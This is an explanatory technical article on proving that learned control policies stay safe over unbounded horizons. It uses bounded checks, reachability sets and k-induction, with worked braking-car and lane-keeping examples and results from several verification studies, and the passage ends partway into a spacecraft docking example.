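# Inferring a learned policy's long-horizon safety from short-horizon verification

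## What does it mean to infer long-horizon safety from short-horizon checks?

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Engineers once wrote these rules by hand, but a learned policy is usually a neural network that acquired its behaviour in training, and people cannot tell what it will do just by reading its parameters. Before such a network steers a car or doses a patient, its designers would like a proof that it will never do a specified kind of harm, however long it runs. Most of the proofs they can obtain cover only a few steps or small versions of the task. Inferring long-horizon safety from short-horizon verification means arguing from these limited proofs to a guarantee with no time limit. The usual method is mathematical induction, in which a finite proof proves infinitely many cases.

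### Closed loops and safety properties

A policy's actions change its surroundings, and the changed surroundings supply its next observation. Policy and environment together make up the closed loop, and the horizon is the number of steps over which one considers the loop's behaviour. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

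Here x is the state (positions, speeds and so on), u(x) is the network's output, and the matrix B converts that output into its effect on the state. F gives the motion that the physics would produce without the network's output, ε is a disturbance from a permitted set, and δ is the length of a time step. Their "avoid" requirement is that no permitted starting state, under any permitted disturbances, leads into a given set of unsafe states at any step from 0 to a fixed horizon T. Long-horizon safety is the same requirement applied to every step, with no limit T.

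This sense of "safety" comes from the theory of computer programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The car never hits the wall" is a safety property, and "the car eventually stops" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation, so a short run can refute "the car never hits the wall". No finite stretch of a run can refute "the car eventually stops", because the car might still stop later. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, "the car stops within 30 steps", because an observer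 at step 30 can see whether it has failed.

The technical meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A proof of safety covers only the states someone listed as unsafe, so it doesn't rule out harms missing from the list.

Verification also differs from testing. A test runs the closed loop from one start, under one sequence of disturbances, and records the outcome, while verification is a mathematical proof that covers every permitted start and disturbance. Lamport wanted proofs because concurrent processes can interleave in an enormous number of ways, which "makes exhaustive testing impossible". Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue similarly that a learned policy's unsafe behaviour may appear only under rare conditions and that experiments alone cannot rule it out. Testing every case would amount to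 verification, but there are always too many cases to test when sensor readings are real-valued.

A verifier's result can also be inconclusive. Many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all reachable states and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the steps covered. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may be unsafe, or those states may all be unreachable.

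### A braking car

A toy example makes it possible to check each argument with numbers. A car drives towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is an integer d, and its speed is an integer v of at most 30. A neural network controls the brakes, and a verifier has already proved that the network brakes in every state. Each step therefore gives

d′ = d − v and v′ = max(v − 1, 0)

At each step, the car moves forward by its current speed and then loses one unit of speed, until it stands still. Any state with d ≤ 0 is a crash.

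Two runs, both starting at speed 6, show how the car behaves:

| Step | Speed | Distance, starting at 22 | Distance, starting at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 22 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 (crash) |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | |

The car that starts at 22 stops one unit short of the wall and stays there, while the car that starts at 20 is safe for four steps and crashes on the fifth. The network correctly braked at every step in both runs, so checking the network alone cannot distinguish them. The outcome depends on the starting distance and speed. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, argues more generally that tools which verify a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system remains safe over time.

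Which checks would show that this car never crashes from any starting state its designers allow, even at steps nobody has simulated?

### Ordinary and strong induction

Ordinary induction proves a statement P(n) for every whole number n, starting from 0, in two parts. The base case is a direct proof of P(0). The inductive step is a proof that, for every k, if P(k) holds then P(k + 1) holds. Together they prove the statement for every n, because P(0) implies P(1), P(1) implies P(2), and so on.

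In strong induction, one may assume all of P(0), P(1), …, P(k) when proving P(k + 1), not just P(k). Lecture slides from the University of Washington derive this rule from ordinary induction by letting Q(k) be the statement that P(0) to P(k) all hold, then applying ordinary induction to Q. Ordinary induction can therefore prove anything that strong induction can, though sometimes less conveniently.

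What strong induction changes in practice is the number of base cases. A textbook example concerns coins worth 4 and 5. Every whole amount from 12 upwards can be made from them, and the step is easy: to pay n, take a way of paying n − 4 and add one more 4. But this step reaches back four places, so it needs four amounts to start from. Direct calculation supplies them:

- 12 = 4 + 4 + 4
- 13 = 4 + 4 + 5
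- 14 = 4 + 5 + 5
- 15 = 5 + 5 + 5

If we checked only 12, the step would prove the claim for 16, 20 and 24, but not for 13 or 17. We also can't start lower, because no combination of these coins makes 11. The number of base cases an argument needs therefore depends on how far back its step reaches, not on how confident we want to be. Without a step, checking a million amounts would prove the claim only for those million.

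Mathematical induction is different from empirical induction, which reasons from many observed cases to a probable conclusion. A million kilometres driven without a crash is empirical evidence, and possibly good evidence, that a car is safe. But however long the record grows, it does not guarantee that the next kilometre will be safe, because it contains no inductive step.

### Two kinds of smaller case

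Induction runs from smaller cases to larger ones, and for a policy "smaller" can mean two different things.

A shorter horizon can mean fewer time steps. P(n) is then the statement that the closed loop, started from any permitted state, reaches no unsafe state during steps 0 to n. The base case covers the start or the first few steps, and the inductive step extends the claim by one time step.

A short horizon can also mean a smaller or nearer task, such as one with fewer boxes to stack, a shorter route, or a start closer to the goal. P(n) is then the statement that the policy is safe throughout every task of size n. The base cases are the smallest tasks, and the inductive step has to show that safe behaviour at one size carries over to the next.

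Both are legitimate uses of the method. Imandra's *Induction*, a documentation page for an industrial theorem prover, describes induction as a technique for any structure that can be built up recursively, with examples that include lists, trees and execution traces. Lists and trees grow with the size of the data, while an execution trace grows with time because it is the sequence of states that a system passes through. The same page notes that choosing the right way to induct is often the key to a difficult problem.

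For the braking car, the two orderings happen to fit together. A car that starts at distance 22 and speed 6 is at distance 16 and speed 5 after one step, and the rest of its run is the same as the run of a car that starts there. If we have already proved the slower, nearer start safe, we need to check only one step to prove the faster one safe.

Most large tasks do not reduce to smaller ones so easily. Stacking five boxes is different from stacking the last five of fifty, because the pile is taller and the robot's network receives inputs that it never received on the small task. A proof would have to show that the large task breaks down into smaller ones, and that the policy handles those parts as it handled the small tasks. A small task can also go on indefinitely. Balancing a single pole is about as small as a control task gets, but it has no last step, so a proof that covers small tasks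 is not the same as a proof that covers short runs.

### Why the question arises for learned policies

A policy is trained in finite episodes. The designers reset the environment after some number of steps or when the task ends, so the policy learns nothing from what would happen later. Once deployed, it keeps acting, and its actions partly determine which states it meets. Marzari and colleagues describe how a policy can be robust at each individual time step and still violate safety, because small errors compound over a long run.

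The computation required limits how far verifying longer runs can help. Akinwande and colleagues tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on twelve benchmark problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose requirements actually hold. On the other two, a quadrotor over 50 steps and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre over 40, neither CLIPPER nor any rival that supported the problem reached a verdict. CLIPPER needed half a second for another 50-step problem but more than 14 minutes for a 30-step navigation problem, so the dynamics and the network also matter a great deal.

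Still, longer horizons are harder for a verifier that works forward in time, because its over-approximation for one step is the input to the next, and the slack accumulates. *Vancomycert* concludes that verifiers of this type are "fundamentally limited" to finite horizons. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) says only that the guarantees are "usually" for bounded horizons and that performance degrades rapidly as horizons grow. This milder wording seems right, because accumulating slack is an obstacle to computing step by step forever, which is only one way to look for a proof.

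Deployment often has no set end. A controller in a medical device or a car runs until somebody switches it off, and it has to stay safe at every step until then. Even where a maximum running time exists, a controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, several hundred times the longest horizon in those benchmarks.

### The form of the argument

Lamport's paper gives a simple example of how an unbounded proof can work. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another process takes messages out. Lamport proved, without enumerating the possible runs, that the buffer never holds fewer than 0 or more than b messages. He defined a set of legitimate states and showed that the program starts in one and that any step from a legitimate state leads to another. The claim therefore holds at every step of every run. MIT OpenCourseWare's textbook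 chapter *Induction* (2015) calls this form of induction for step-by-step processes the Invariant Principle.

Daggitt and colleagues apply the pattern to a network. A car follows a straight road in a crosswind, and the network receives two noisy readings of the car's sideways position, the current one and the one before. It answers with a change of sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Their proof has two halves:

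- **A condition on the network.** Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the output must differ by less than 1.25 from the previous reading minus twice the current one. In effect, the network has to steer back against both the car's displacement and its drift. The condition concerns a single evaluation of the network, so existing network verifiers can check it.
- **A proof about the car.** Any controller that meets the condition, whether or not it is a neural network, keeps the car on the road at every step. This half is an induction over time, and the researchers carried it out in four different theorem provers.

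A one-step check, together with the induction and a model of how wind, position and velocity interact, thus supports a guarantee for any number of steps. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so the theorem does not apply if the wind shifts by 2. Daggitt and colleagues also note that continuous equations would describe the car better than the discrete steps they chose for simplicity.

For the braking car, an argument of the same form needs a base case, an inductive step and a faithful model. The base case is that every permitted start has d > 0, with a direct check of the next few steps as well if the inductive step reaches back that far. The inductive step is that a car that has been safe up to step n is still safe at step n + 1. This can be proved by k-induction, which assumes k safe steps in a row, or with an inductive invariant, which replaces "no crash so far" with a stronger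 statement that is easier to carry forward. The model is faithful if the real car moves as the two equations prescribe. The verifier's proof that the network always brakes covers part of this. But whether braking takes off one unit of speed at every step depends on the brake pads, tyres and road surface, so somebody has to establish it by measurement.

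## What does a safety check over a fixed number of steps prove?

A bounded check proves that the closed loop reaches no unsafe state within N steps from any permitted starting state. It can serve as the base case of an induction, but by itself it proves nothing about step N + 1.

Let the car start at distance 460 and speed 30. It covers 30 units in the first step, 29 in the second and so on, which adds up to n(61 − n)/2 units after n steps. For n = 27 that is 459 units, so the car is 1 unit from the wall. Its speed is still 3, and the next step takes it into the wall. A car that starts 6 units further back stops in time:

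| Step | Speed | Distance, starting at 460 | Distance, starting at 466 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 26 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 28 | 2 | −2 (crash) | 4 |
| 29 | 1 | | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | | 1 |

Both cars correctly pass a 27-step check, since neither has touched the wall by then. But the first car could never have stopped in time, because braking from speed 30 takes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 units. The check tests only whether the distance to the wall is still positive, which doesn't rule out a crash that has already become unavoidable.

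### Unrolling the loop into one problem

One way to carry out a bounded check is to write out the closed loop once for every step and hand the whole thing to a solver as a single problem. This is bounded model checking. For the car, the solver looks for distances and speeds that meet three conditions at once:

- d₀ = 460 and v₀ = 30
- dᵢ₊₁ = dᵢ − vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁ = max(vᵢ − 1, 0), for every i from 0 to N − 1
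- dᵢ ≤ 0 for at least one i from 0 to N

The last condition requires a crash, so the check passes if the solver proves that no solution exists. There is no solution for N = 27, but for N = 28 the solver returns the run in the table, which engineers can replay and study. We can check all 1,271 starts in the same problem by replacing the first line with ranges, so that d₀ may be any whole number from 460 to 500 and v₀ any from 0 to 30.

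The toy problem is easy because a verifier has already proved that the network always brakes, so the network itself can be left out. Normally the problem includes a copy of the network for each step. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit whose input could have either sign doubles the number of combinations to check. Twenty such units give about a million combinations in one step and about 10¹⁸ over three steps. Solvers can often rule out most combinations without examining them, but not always. Marzari and colleagues point out that exact verification is NP-hard even for a single evaluation of the network, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

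### Propagating a set of reachable states

The main alternative is to over-approximate the set of reachable states one step at a time, starting from the permitted initial states and using each set to compute the next. In the simplest version, which Akinwande and colleagues call concrete reachability, each set is a box, defined by a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. Each step is a small problem, however long the run.

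The verifier's bounds on the car's speed and distance can loosen as the number of steps grows. Suppose it can prove only that each step takes between 0.9 and 1 unit off the car's speed, when the true figure is always 1. After n steps, its upper bound on the speed is too high by 0.1n, and its lower bound on the distance is too low by n(n − 1)/20, which is 4.5 units after 10 steps and 30 units after 25. The error in the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though the error in each step's braking is constant. A car that starts at distance 480 and speed 30 actually stops 15 units short of the wall. But at step 25, when the car is still 30 units away, the verifier's lower bound on the distance reaches 0 and the check becomes inconclusive.

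Boxes also lose information because they bound each state variable separately. A car at distance 16 and speed 5 stops in time, and so does a car at distance 22 and speed 6. The smallest box around these two states also contains distance 16 with speed 6, which ends in a crash. Rotation makes this worse. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, so a verifier that draws a new box after every such turn inflates the area 1,024-fold in ten steps, while the true set keeps its size. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues suspect it is why another tool, CORA, outperforms their verifier CLIPPER on vehicles that turn. On a 50-step problem with a small wheeled vehicle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79.

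CORA describes its sets with zonotopes, polytopes whose faces can slant, so it follows a rotating set more closely. But it needs more computation as the number of state variables grows, and it failed to decide a six-variable problem that CLIPPER solved in 3.5 seconds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes each set with a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The method keeps the polynomial almost linear so that a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel. Shen and Chou warn that over-approximation error can still accumulate over long horizons.

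A verifier can also avoid redrawing the set at every step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) contrasts applying a one-step bound T times with bounding, once, a computation that contains T copies of the closed loop. The second option gives tighter sets because it tracks how later states depend on earlier ones, but the problem grows with each step, as in bounded model checking. According to *OVERT* (2021), every further step adds about as many constraints as the one before, and the difficulty of solving them can rise quickly. *OVERT* therefore mixes the two options, for example by computing nine quick one-step sets, then a single tight set for step 10, and continuing from there. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) encodes the physics and the network as one optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, but solves it afresh for each step. On the wheeled vehicle,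 Akinwande and colleagues measured four and a half hours for *OVERT*'s tool and 66 minutes for the newer one, so CLIPPER's 79 seconds is a big improvement over its predecessors.

Finally, the verifier can split a set into pieces and follow each piece separately. Smaller pieces have tighter bounds, but halving the range of every variable just once in a 12-variable drone model produces 4,096 boxes. Marzari and colleagues note that splitting can require exponentially many verification calls in the worst case. Choosing the splits well helps. With a limit of 96 pieces, CLIPPER obtained final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter when it could split in the middle of a run as well as at the start.

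### Training policies to be verifiable for longer

All these methods take the policy as given. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, instead trained the policy so that a verifier could check it over more steps. Their training signal combines the usual reward with a penalty for observed violations and a penalty computed from the verifier's bounds on the states reachable within K steps.

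They begin with a small K and raise it in stages, which is called a curriculum. A change that makes step 40 safe could make step 12 unsafe, so the procedure stores the starting regions that violated safety, or nearly did, and keeps training on them. To save memory, it also computes the bounds in segments, each starting from the previous one's final bounds. This discards information, as redrawing a box does, but Wu and colleagues argue that the training keeps the bounds tight. If some starting regions still fail at the end, the procedure groups them by type of violation and trains a separate copy of the policy for each group. At deployment, the starting state determines which copy is used.

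The table compares their results with those of other safe-reinforcement-learning methods. The horizon is the largest number of steps for which the verifier could prove every permitted start safe.

| Task | State variables | Horizon, Wu and colleagues | Horizon, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
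| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The gap is large, though these numbers overstate it for lane following, where the verifier could prove one of the other policies safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region. That policy's verified horizon was still only 7 steps, because the measure requires every start to pass. This requirement explains less of the gap in the drone results. With moving obstacles, all but one of the other methods produced policies that the verifier could not prove safe for 50 steps from any part of the region. Yet in simulation, many of those policies stayed safe for 500 steps from more than 99% of sampled starts. A short verified horizon can therefore come from loose bounds as well as from a dangerous policy, and the curriculum addresses both.

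Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states per task and found no violation by their own policies over 500 steps. This is good evidence that the policies stay safe beyond the verified horizon, but it isn't a proof, and they acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant. The proofs also apply to neural networks that approximate the physics, not to the physics itself. In lane following, verifiability greatly reduced the policy's average reward, which was 214 against 383 for the best alternative.

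The curriculum has no inductive step, although it looks a little like induction because it moves from shorter horizons to longer ones. A proof for 79 steps makes it easier to train a policy that is safe for 80, but the verifier still has to check the 80th step, and the method doesn't cover the 81st.

### Where verified horizons stand

Two of the same researchers co-wrote a follow-up for systems whose physics is unknown, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026). Its method learns a model of the environment, widens each prediction by a margin calibrated on data, and again trains over a growing horizon. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, its guarantees remain useful to 50 steps and beyond, while those for the other methods become useless after 20. But these guarantees are lower bounds on the probability that a run stays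 safe, so they don't extend the 2024 proofs to more steps.

The longest non-probabilistic proofs in these works cover between 15 and 80 steps, depending on the task. The more recent benchmark results of Akinwande and colleagues stop at 50 steps, which isn't evidence of a decline in the field because their benchmarks came with fixed networks and horizons, whereas Wu and colleagues could train networks for verifiability and extend the horizon as far as possible. The length of a step also differs between problems. A designer can halve the number of steps by doubling the length of each, but the resulting model is coarser and leaves more time unexamined between steps.

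A proof over a fixed number of steps is enough if the task ends within those steps. For example, if a drone passes some obstacles and lands within 50 steps, a 50-step proof covers the whole flight.

### When a bounded check is a complete proof

A bounded check can also prove that a system will never crash, however long it runs. Suppose a system has finitely many states and the possible next states depend only on the current one. If a run visits a state twice before crashing, we can cut out everything between the two visits to get a shorter run to the same crash. Every reachable crash therefore lies at the end of some path with no repeated state. Once N reaches the length of the longest such path, an N-step check covers every reachable crash. The smallest N that suffices is called the completeness threshold.

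The car's speed falls at every step until it reaches 0, and from then on the state stays the same. A car that starts at a speed of 30 or less stops within 30 steps, so a 30-step check proves safety forever. A shorter check, such as the 27-step one, can't prove safety for every start, because a car that starts at distance 465 and speed 30 first hits the wall on step 30.

The length of the longest path without a repeated state is a sufficient depth for the check, but it can be far more than necessary. A robot that moves freely on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, can reach any cell in at most 198 moves, so a 198-step check is complete. But a path that winds through the grid row by row can visit all 10,000 cells without repeating one, which takes 9,999 moves. A solver can search for paths without repeated states by requiring all the states on a path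 to differ, but for 10,000 states that takes about 50 million pairwise comparisons.

A verifier that computes sets of reachable states can also stop when a step adds no new states. Suppose that the set for step N lies entirely inside the union of the sets for steps 0 to N − 1, and that none of those sets contains an unsafe state. Every successor of a state in those earlier sets lies in the sets for steps 1 to N, and therefore in the earlier sets too, so the system can never leave them or reach an unsafe state. The argument also holds when the sets are over-approximations, and a method based on template polyhedra automates the test for neural policies.

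Most learned controllers have real-valued states, so a run may never repeat a state. For example, a car that starts at speed 30 and halves its speed at each step travels 30, 15, 7.5 units and so on. The total always stays below 60, so the car is safe forever if it starts at distance 60. But its speed is different at every step, so the longest path without a repetition is infinite. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, which makes the threshold finite in principle. However, for a model with 12 variables of 32 bits each, the only general bound is the number of states, about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

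A threshold can exist even when the number of possible states is infinite. The original braking car would still have a threshold of 30 if its distance were a real number, because its speed reaches zero within 30 steps. A designer who can find a quantity that must run out within a known number of steps knows how many steps to check. A policy that keeps a car in its lane has no obvious quantity of this kind, because the car is meant to keep driving.

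Such a system may return to a region it has visited even if it never returns to exactly the same state. Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, use this for tasks that repeat. In one example, a car shuttles between two positions, A and B. They train one policy for each direction and verify that each completes its trip safely within a fixed number of steps, starting from anywhere in a specified region. They also verify that the return trip ends inside the region where the outward trip began. Two bounded checks then cover any number of round trips. Slack can make this check fail too, because the over-approximation at the end of the cycle may extend outside the starting region even when the real car always returns to it.

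## When does strong induction extend a short check to every horizon?

Wang and Zhu's two checks cover any number of round trips because each trip ends where the next one may begin. Most tasks don't split into trips like this, so the argument has to show that safety persists from one step to the next. The standard method is k-induction, a form of strong induction in which the proof that a state is safe may assume that the k states before it were safe, for some fixed k. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck introduced it in *Checking Safety Properties Using Induction and a SAT-Solver* (2000), where they used it to verify digital circuits.

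### The base case and the step

A proof by k-induction has two parts:

- **Base case.** In every run from a permitted start, the first k states are safe.
- **Inductive step.** If the closed loop passes through any k safe states in a row, the next state is safe as well.

The base case is a bounded check over steps 0 to k − 1. For the inductive step, a solver looks for a chain of k + 1 states, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ, in which each state is a possible successor of the one before, s₀ to sₖ₋₁ are safe, and sₖ is unsafe. If the solver proves that no such chain exists, the inductive step holds.

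Together, the base case and the inductive step rule out a violation at any time. Suppose some run from a permitted start reaches an unsafe state, and let n be the first step at which this happens. The base case covers steps 0 to k − 1, so n is at least k. The run therefore has k states immediately before step n, and they are all safe because n is the first failure. The inductive step then implies that the state at step n is safe too, which is a contradiction.

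With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. For larger k, the proof needs k base cases because its step reaches back k places. The coin argument needed four starting amounts for the same reason.

Full strong induction would let us assume that every state since the start of the run was safe. With k-induction, we assume this only of the last k states and ignore where the run began. This discards information that might have been useful, but it makes the problem finite, because the same short chain of states can represent any part of a run, from its beginning to its millionth step.

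Strong induction helps in the following example. A car drives without stopping along a lane that extends 1 unit to either side of its centre line. The network steers so that the car's next sideways position is a quarter of the sum of its current and previous positions, plus the effect of the wind, which is at most 0.4 in either direction. A state consists of the current and previous positions, and it is safe if the current position is inside the lane.

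The induction step fails for k = 1. A car at position 0.9 is safe, but if its previous position was 5, its next one can be 5.9/4 = 1.475 even without wind. The step holds for k = 2, because after two safe states in a row the last two positions were both inside the lane, so the next one is at most 2/4 + 0.4 = 0.9 from the centre. If the first two states are also safe from every permitted start, the car stays in its lane forever. This proof doesn't require a quantity that runs out or a state that repeats, and it allows the wind to change at every step.

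### Why safe runs do not supply the step

The inductive step must hold for every chain of k safe states, including those the system can't reach. Any number of safe runs from permitted starting states leaves most of these chains unchecked.

Restricting the inductive step to reachable states would be convenient, but it would require knowing which states are reachable. Knowing the exact set would already settle whether the system is safe.

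Engineers can also start simulations from arbitrary states instead of permitted ones. This tests the inductive step better and can find a counterexample, but it can't prove the step when the states are real-valued, because there are too many to test.

A counterexample to the inductive step may start in a state that the system never reaches. If so, it shows only that the proof failed for this value of k, not that the system is unsafe. A counterexample to the base case starts in a permitted initial state, so it is a real safety violation in the modelled system.

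### The braking car needs k = 31

Suppose the braking car can start at any distance from 466 to 500 and any speed from 0 to 30. It is safe from all of these starts, because braking from speed 30 takes 465 units of distance. The property to prove is d > 0.

For k = 1, the step fails at distance 1 and speed 1, a safe state from which the car hits the wall immediately. For k = 3, it fails at distance 6 and speed 3, since the distance goes from 6 to 3 to 1 to 0. In general, a car at speed k and distance k(k + 1)/2 passes through k safe states and then crashes. The last of these counterexamples is at k = 30:

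| Step | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 465 |
| 1 | 29 | 435 |
| 2 | 28 | 406 |
| … | … | … |
| 28 | 2 | 3 |
| 29 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 (crash) |

The 30 states from step 0 to step 29 are safe, and the 31st is a crash. The car can't get into this situation from a permitted start, because only a car that starts at speed 30 ever has speed 30, and every permitted start is at least 466 units from the wall. The solver reports the chain anyway, because the induction step doesn't include the constraint on permitted starts.

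The induction step holds at k = 31. No car in the model is faster than 30, so any car stops within 30 steps of braking. The last of 31 consecutive safe states therefore has speed 0 and a positive distance, and the next state is identical, so it is also safe.

k-induction doesn't help here, because the base case for k = 31 covers steps 0 to 30, and a 30-step check was already a complete proof for this car. The lane-keeping car is a better example of the advantage, since it never stops and yet k = 2 is enough. The k required depends on how many safe states in a row it takes to rule out the dangerous situations. Two are enough for the lane-keeping car because its next position depends only on its last two. But a braking car can be unable to avoid the wall for 30 steps before it hits it, and d > 0 holds throughout those steps, so the property doesn't distinguish it from a car that will stop in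 time.

### Rescuing a failed step

When the step fails, the obvious remedy is to increase k. This never makes the step harder to satisfy, because any k + 1 safe states in a row end with k safe states in a row. It can help because a longer chain excludes states that the system can enter only through an unsafe one, such as the state of the lane-keeping car that was at position 5 a moment ago.

But a larger k takes more computation, because each extra step adds another copy of the network to the solver's problem. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) reports run times for bounded checks of a lunar lander, which copy the network in a similar way. Going from 5 steps to 10 multiplied the run time by between 8 and 11, depending on the angle the lander was allowed to reach.

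Sometimes no k is large enough. Suppose we add a handbrake to the model of the braking car. A stopped car stays put if its handbrake is on, but may either stay put or roll forward by one unit if it is off. Every permitted start has the handbrake on, and nothing releases it, so the car is as safe as before. But the inductive step now fails for every k, because a car at distance 1 with its handbrake off can stand still for any number of steps and then roll into the wall.

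Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck dealt with such cases by having the solver consider only chains that never repeat a state. The solver still can't miss a reachable crash, because the shortest run to a crash never repeats a state, as we saw with completeness thresholds. The car that waits at distance 1 is then no longer a counterexample. But a car that starts 500 units away and rolls through 500 different distances is still a counterexample, so if the model allows distances up to 500, the proof needs k = 501.

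For a safe system with finitely many states, this version of the step always succeeds once k is large enough, because no chain of distinct states can be longer than the number of states. That argument doesn't apply to real-valued states. Suppose the car can roll by any distance from 0 to 1. Starting at distance 1 from the wall, it can move forward by tiny amounts for any number of steps without repeating a position, then roll the rest of the way to the wall. So for every k, there is a chain of k different safe states followed by a crash.

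We can remove this problem by proving a stronger property: d > 0 and the handbrake is on. The chains that caused the problem all begin with the handbrake off, so the stronger property rules them out, and the induction step holds at k = 31 again, even with real-valued distances. The stronger property is easier to prove here because the solver may also assume it for the earlier states.

Strengthening the property can also reduce k. If the designers allow only starts with speeds up to 10, adding "the speed is at most 10" to the property reduces k from 31 to 11. Adding "the car is further from the wall than its braking distance" reduces it to 1. k-inductive barrier certificates use both a strengthened property and several steps of history.

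In principle, every safe system has a suitable strengthening, because the property "this state is reachable from a permitted start" works with k = 1. But someone has to find a usable description of such a property, and no method is sure to find one. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for the neural systems they study, every bounded check is decidable but unbounded verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every such system. A verifier that keeps raising k may therefore run forever on a safe policy.

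### Controllers for computer networks

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied k-induction to learned policies that manage internet traffic. For each k, their tool, whiRL 2.0, first runs a bounded check, and if this finds a violation, the property is false. Otherwise the tool checks whether the inductive step holds, and if it does, the property is true. If neither check gives an answer, the tool adds 1 to k and repeats both until it reaches a time limit. The previous version had only the bounded checks, so it could find violations but could rarely prove that there were none.

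whiRL 2.0's most informative case is Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer should send data. Aurora's network has 48 hidden units and receives three statistics about delays and how much data got through for each of its last ten decisions. After each decision, the newest statistics replace the oldest, so consecutive states share nine of their ten entries, much as consecutive states of the lane-keeping car share a position. whiRL 2.0 uses this overlap to reduce the number of combinations the solver has to consider.

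Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties:

| If these conditions persist | Aurora eventually | k | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no delay, and data arrives as fast as the computer sends it | raises its sending rate | 2 | a few seconds |
| Almost no delay, but the computer sends at least twice as fast as data arrives | lowers its sending rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |

To prove the first property, the solver looked for two consecutive states, under those conditions, in which Aurora fails to raise the rate both times, and showed that there are none. Any two consecutive decisions under those conditions therefore include at least one increase. This is stronger than proving that Aurora eventually raises the rate, because it sets a deadline. A liveness property with a deadline is a safety property, as we saw with the car that has to stop within 30 steps.

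Amir and colleagues need no separate base case because they treat every state as a possible start. This suits a congestion controller, which should recover from any situation. It also means that a check from all permitted starts covers every later point in a run, since each later state is itself a permitted start. The same approach would not work for the braking car, because a crash is unavoidable from some of its states.

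Amir and colleagues could not prove that Aurora never lowers its rate under excellent conditions, because earlier work had shown that it sometimes does, and no value of k can prove a false property. They instead used a binary search to bound the size of this mistaken decrease. Each query concerns a single evaluation of the network, and the bound covers every input that meets the conditions, so it holds at every step of every run.

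They also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned a similar average reward. The copies failed on different kinds of input. Some failed only when the highest recent ratio of sending speed to arrival speed was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute size of the ratios mattered. Policies that perform equally well in training can therefore satisfy different safety properties, which is another reason not to infer from good performance that the inductive step holds.

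A second policy, Pensieve, chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a streamed video. The property to verify is that it reduces the resolution before the download ends if the connection is poor. whiRL 2.0 proved this with k = 1 in about 20 minutes, but under fairly narrow assumptions. Each chunk contains 4 seconds of video, and the last eight downloads all took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. Under these assumptions, the solver showed that the highest resolution is never the policy's most likely choice. This covers a steadily slow connection, but not one that alternates between fast and slow.

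The third policy, a job scheduler called DeepRM, didn't require k-induction. A check of single decisions showed that when all the jobs in its queue are identical, DeepRM always rates starting the second job above waiting, even if the computer has no free capacity. DeepRM therefore violates two of the three properties engineers wanted, and not just in rare cases.

### Docking a spacecraft

Aurora's conditions refer to a short window of recent history, which suits a small k. Spacecraft docking is a harder case because the manoeuvres take longer. In the benchmark, a 12-kilogram craft uses thrusters to approach a target. Its state is two coordinates and two velocities, and it must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer.

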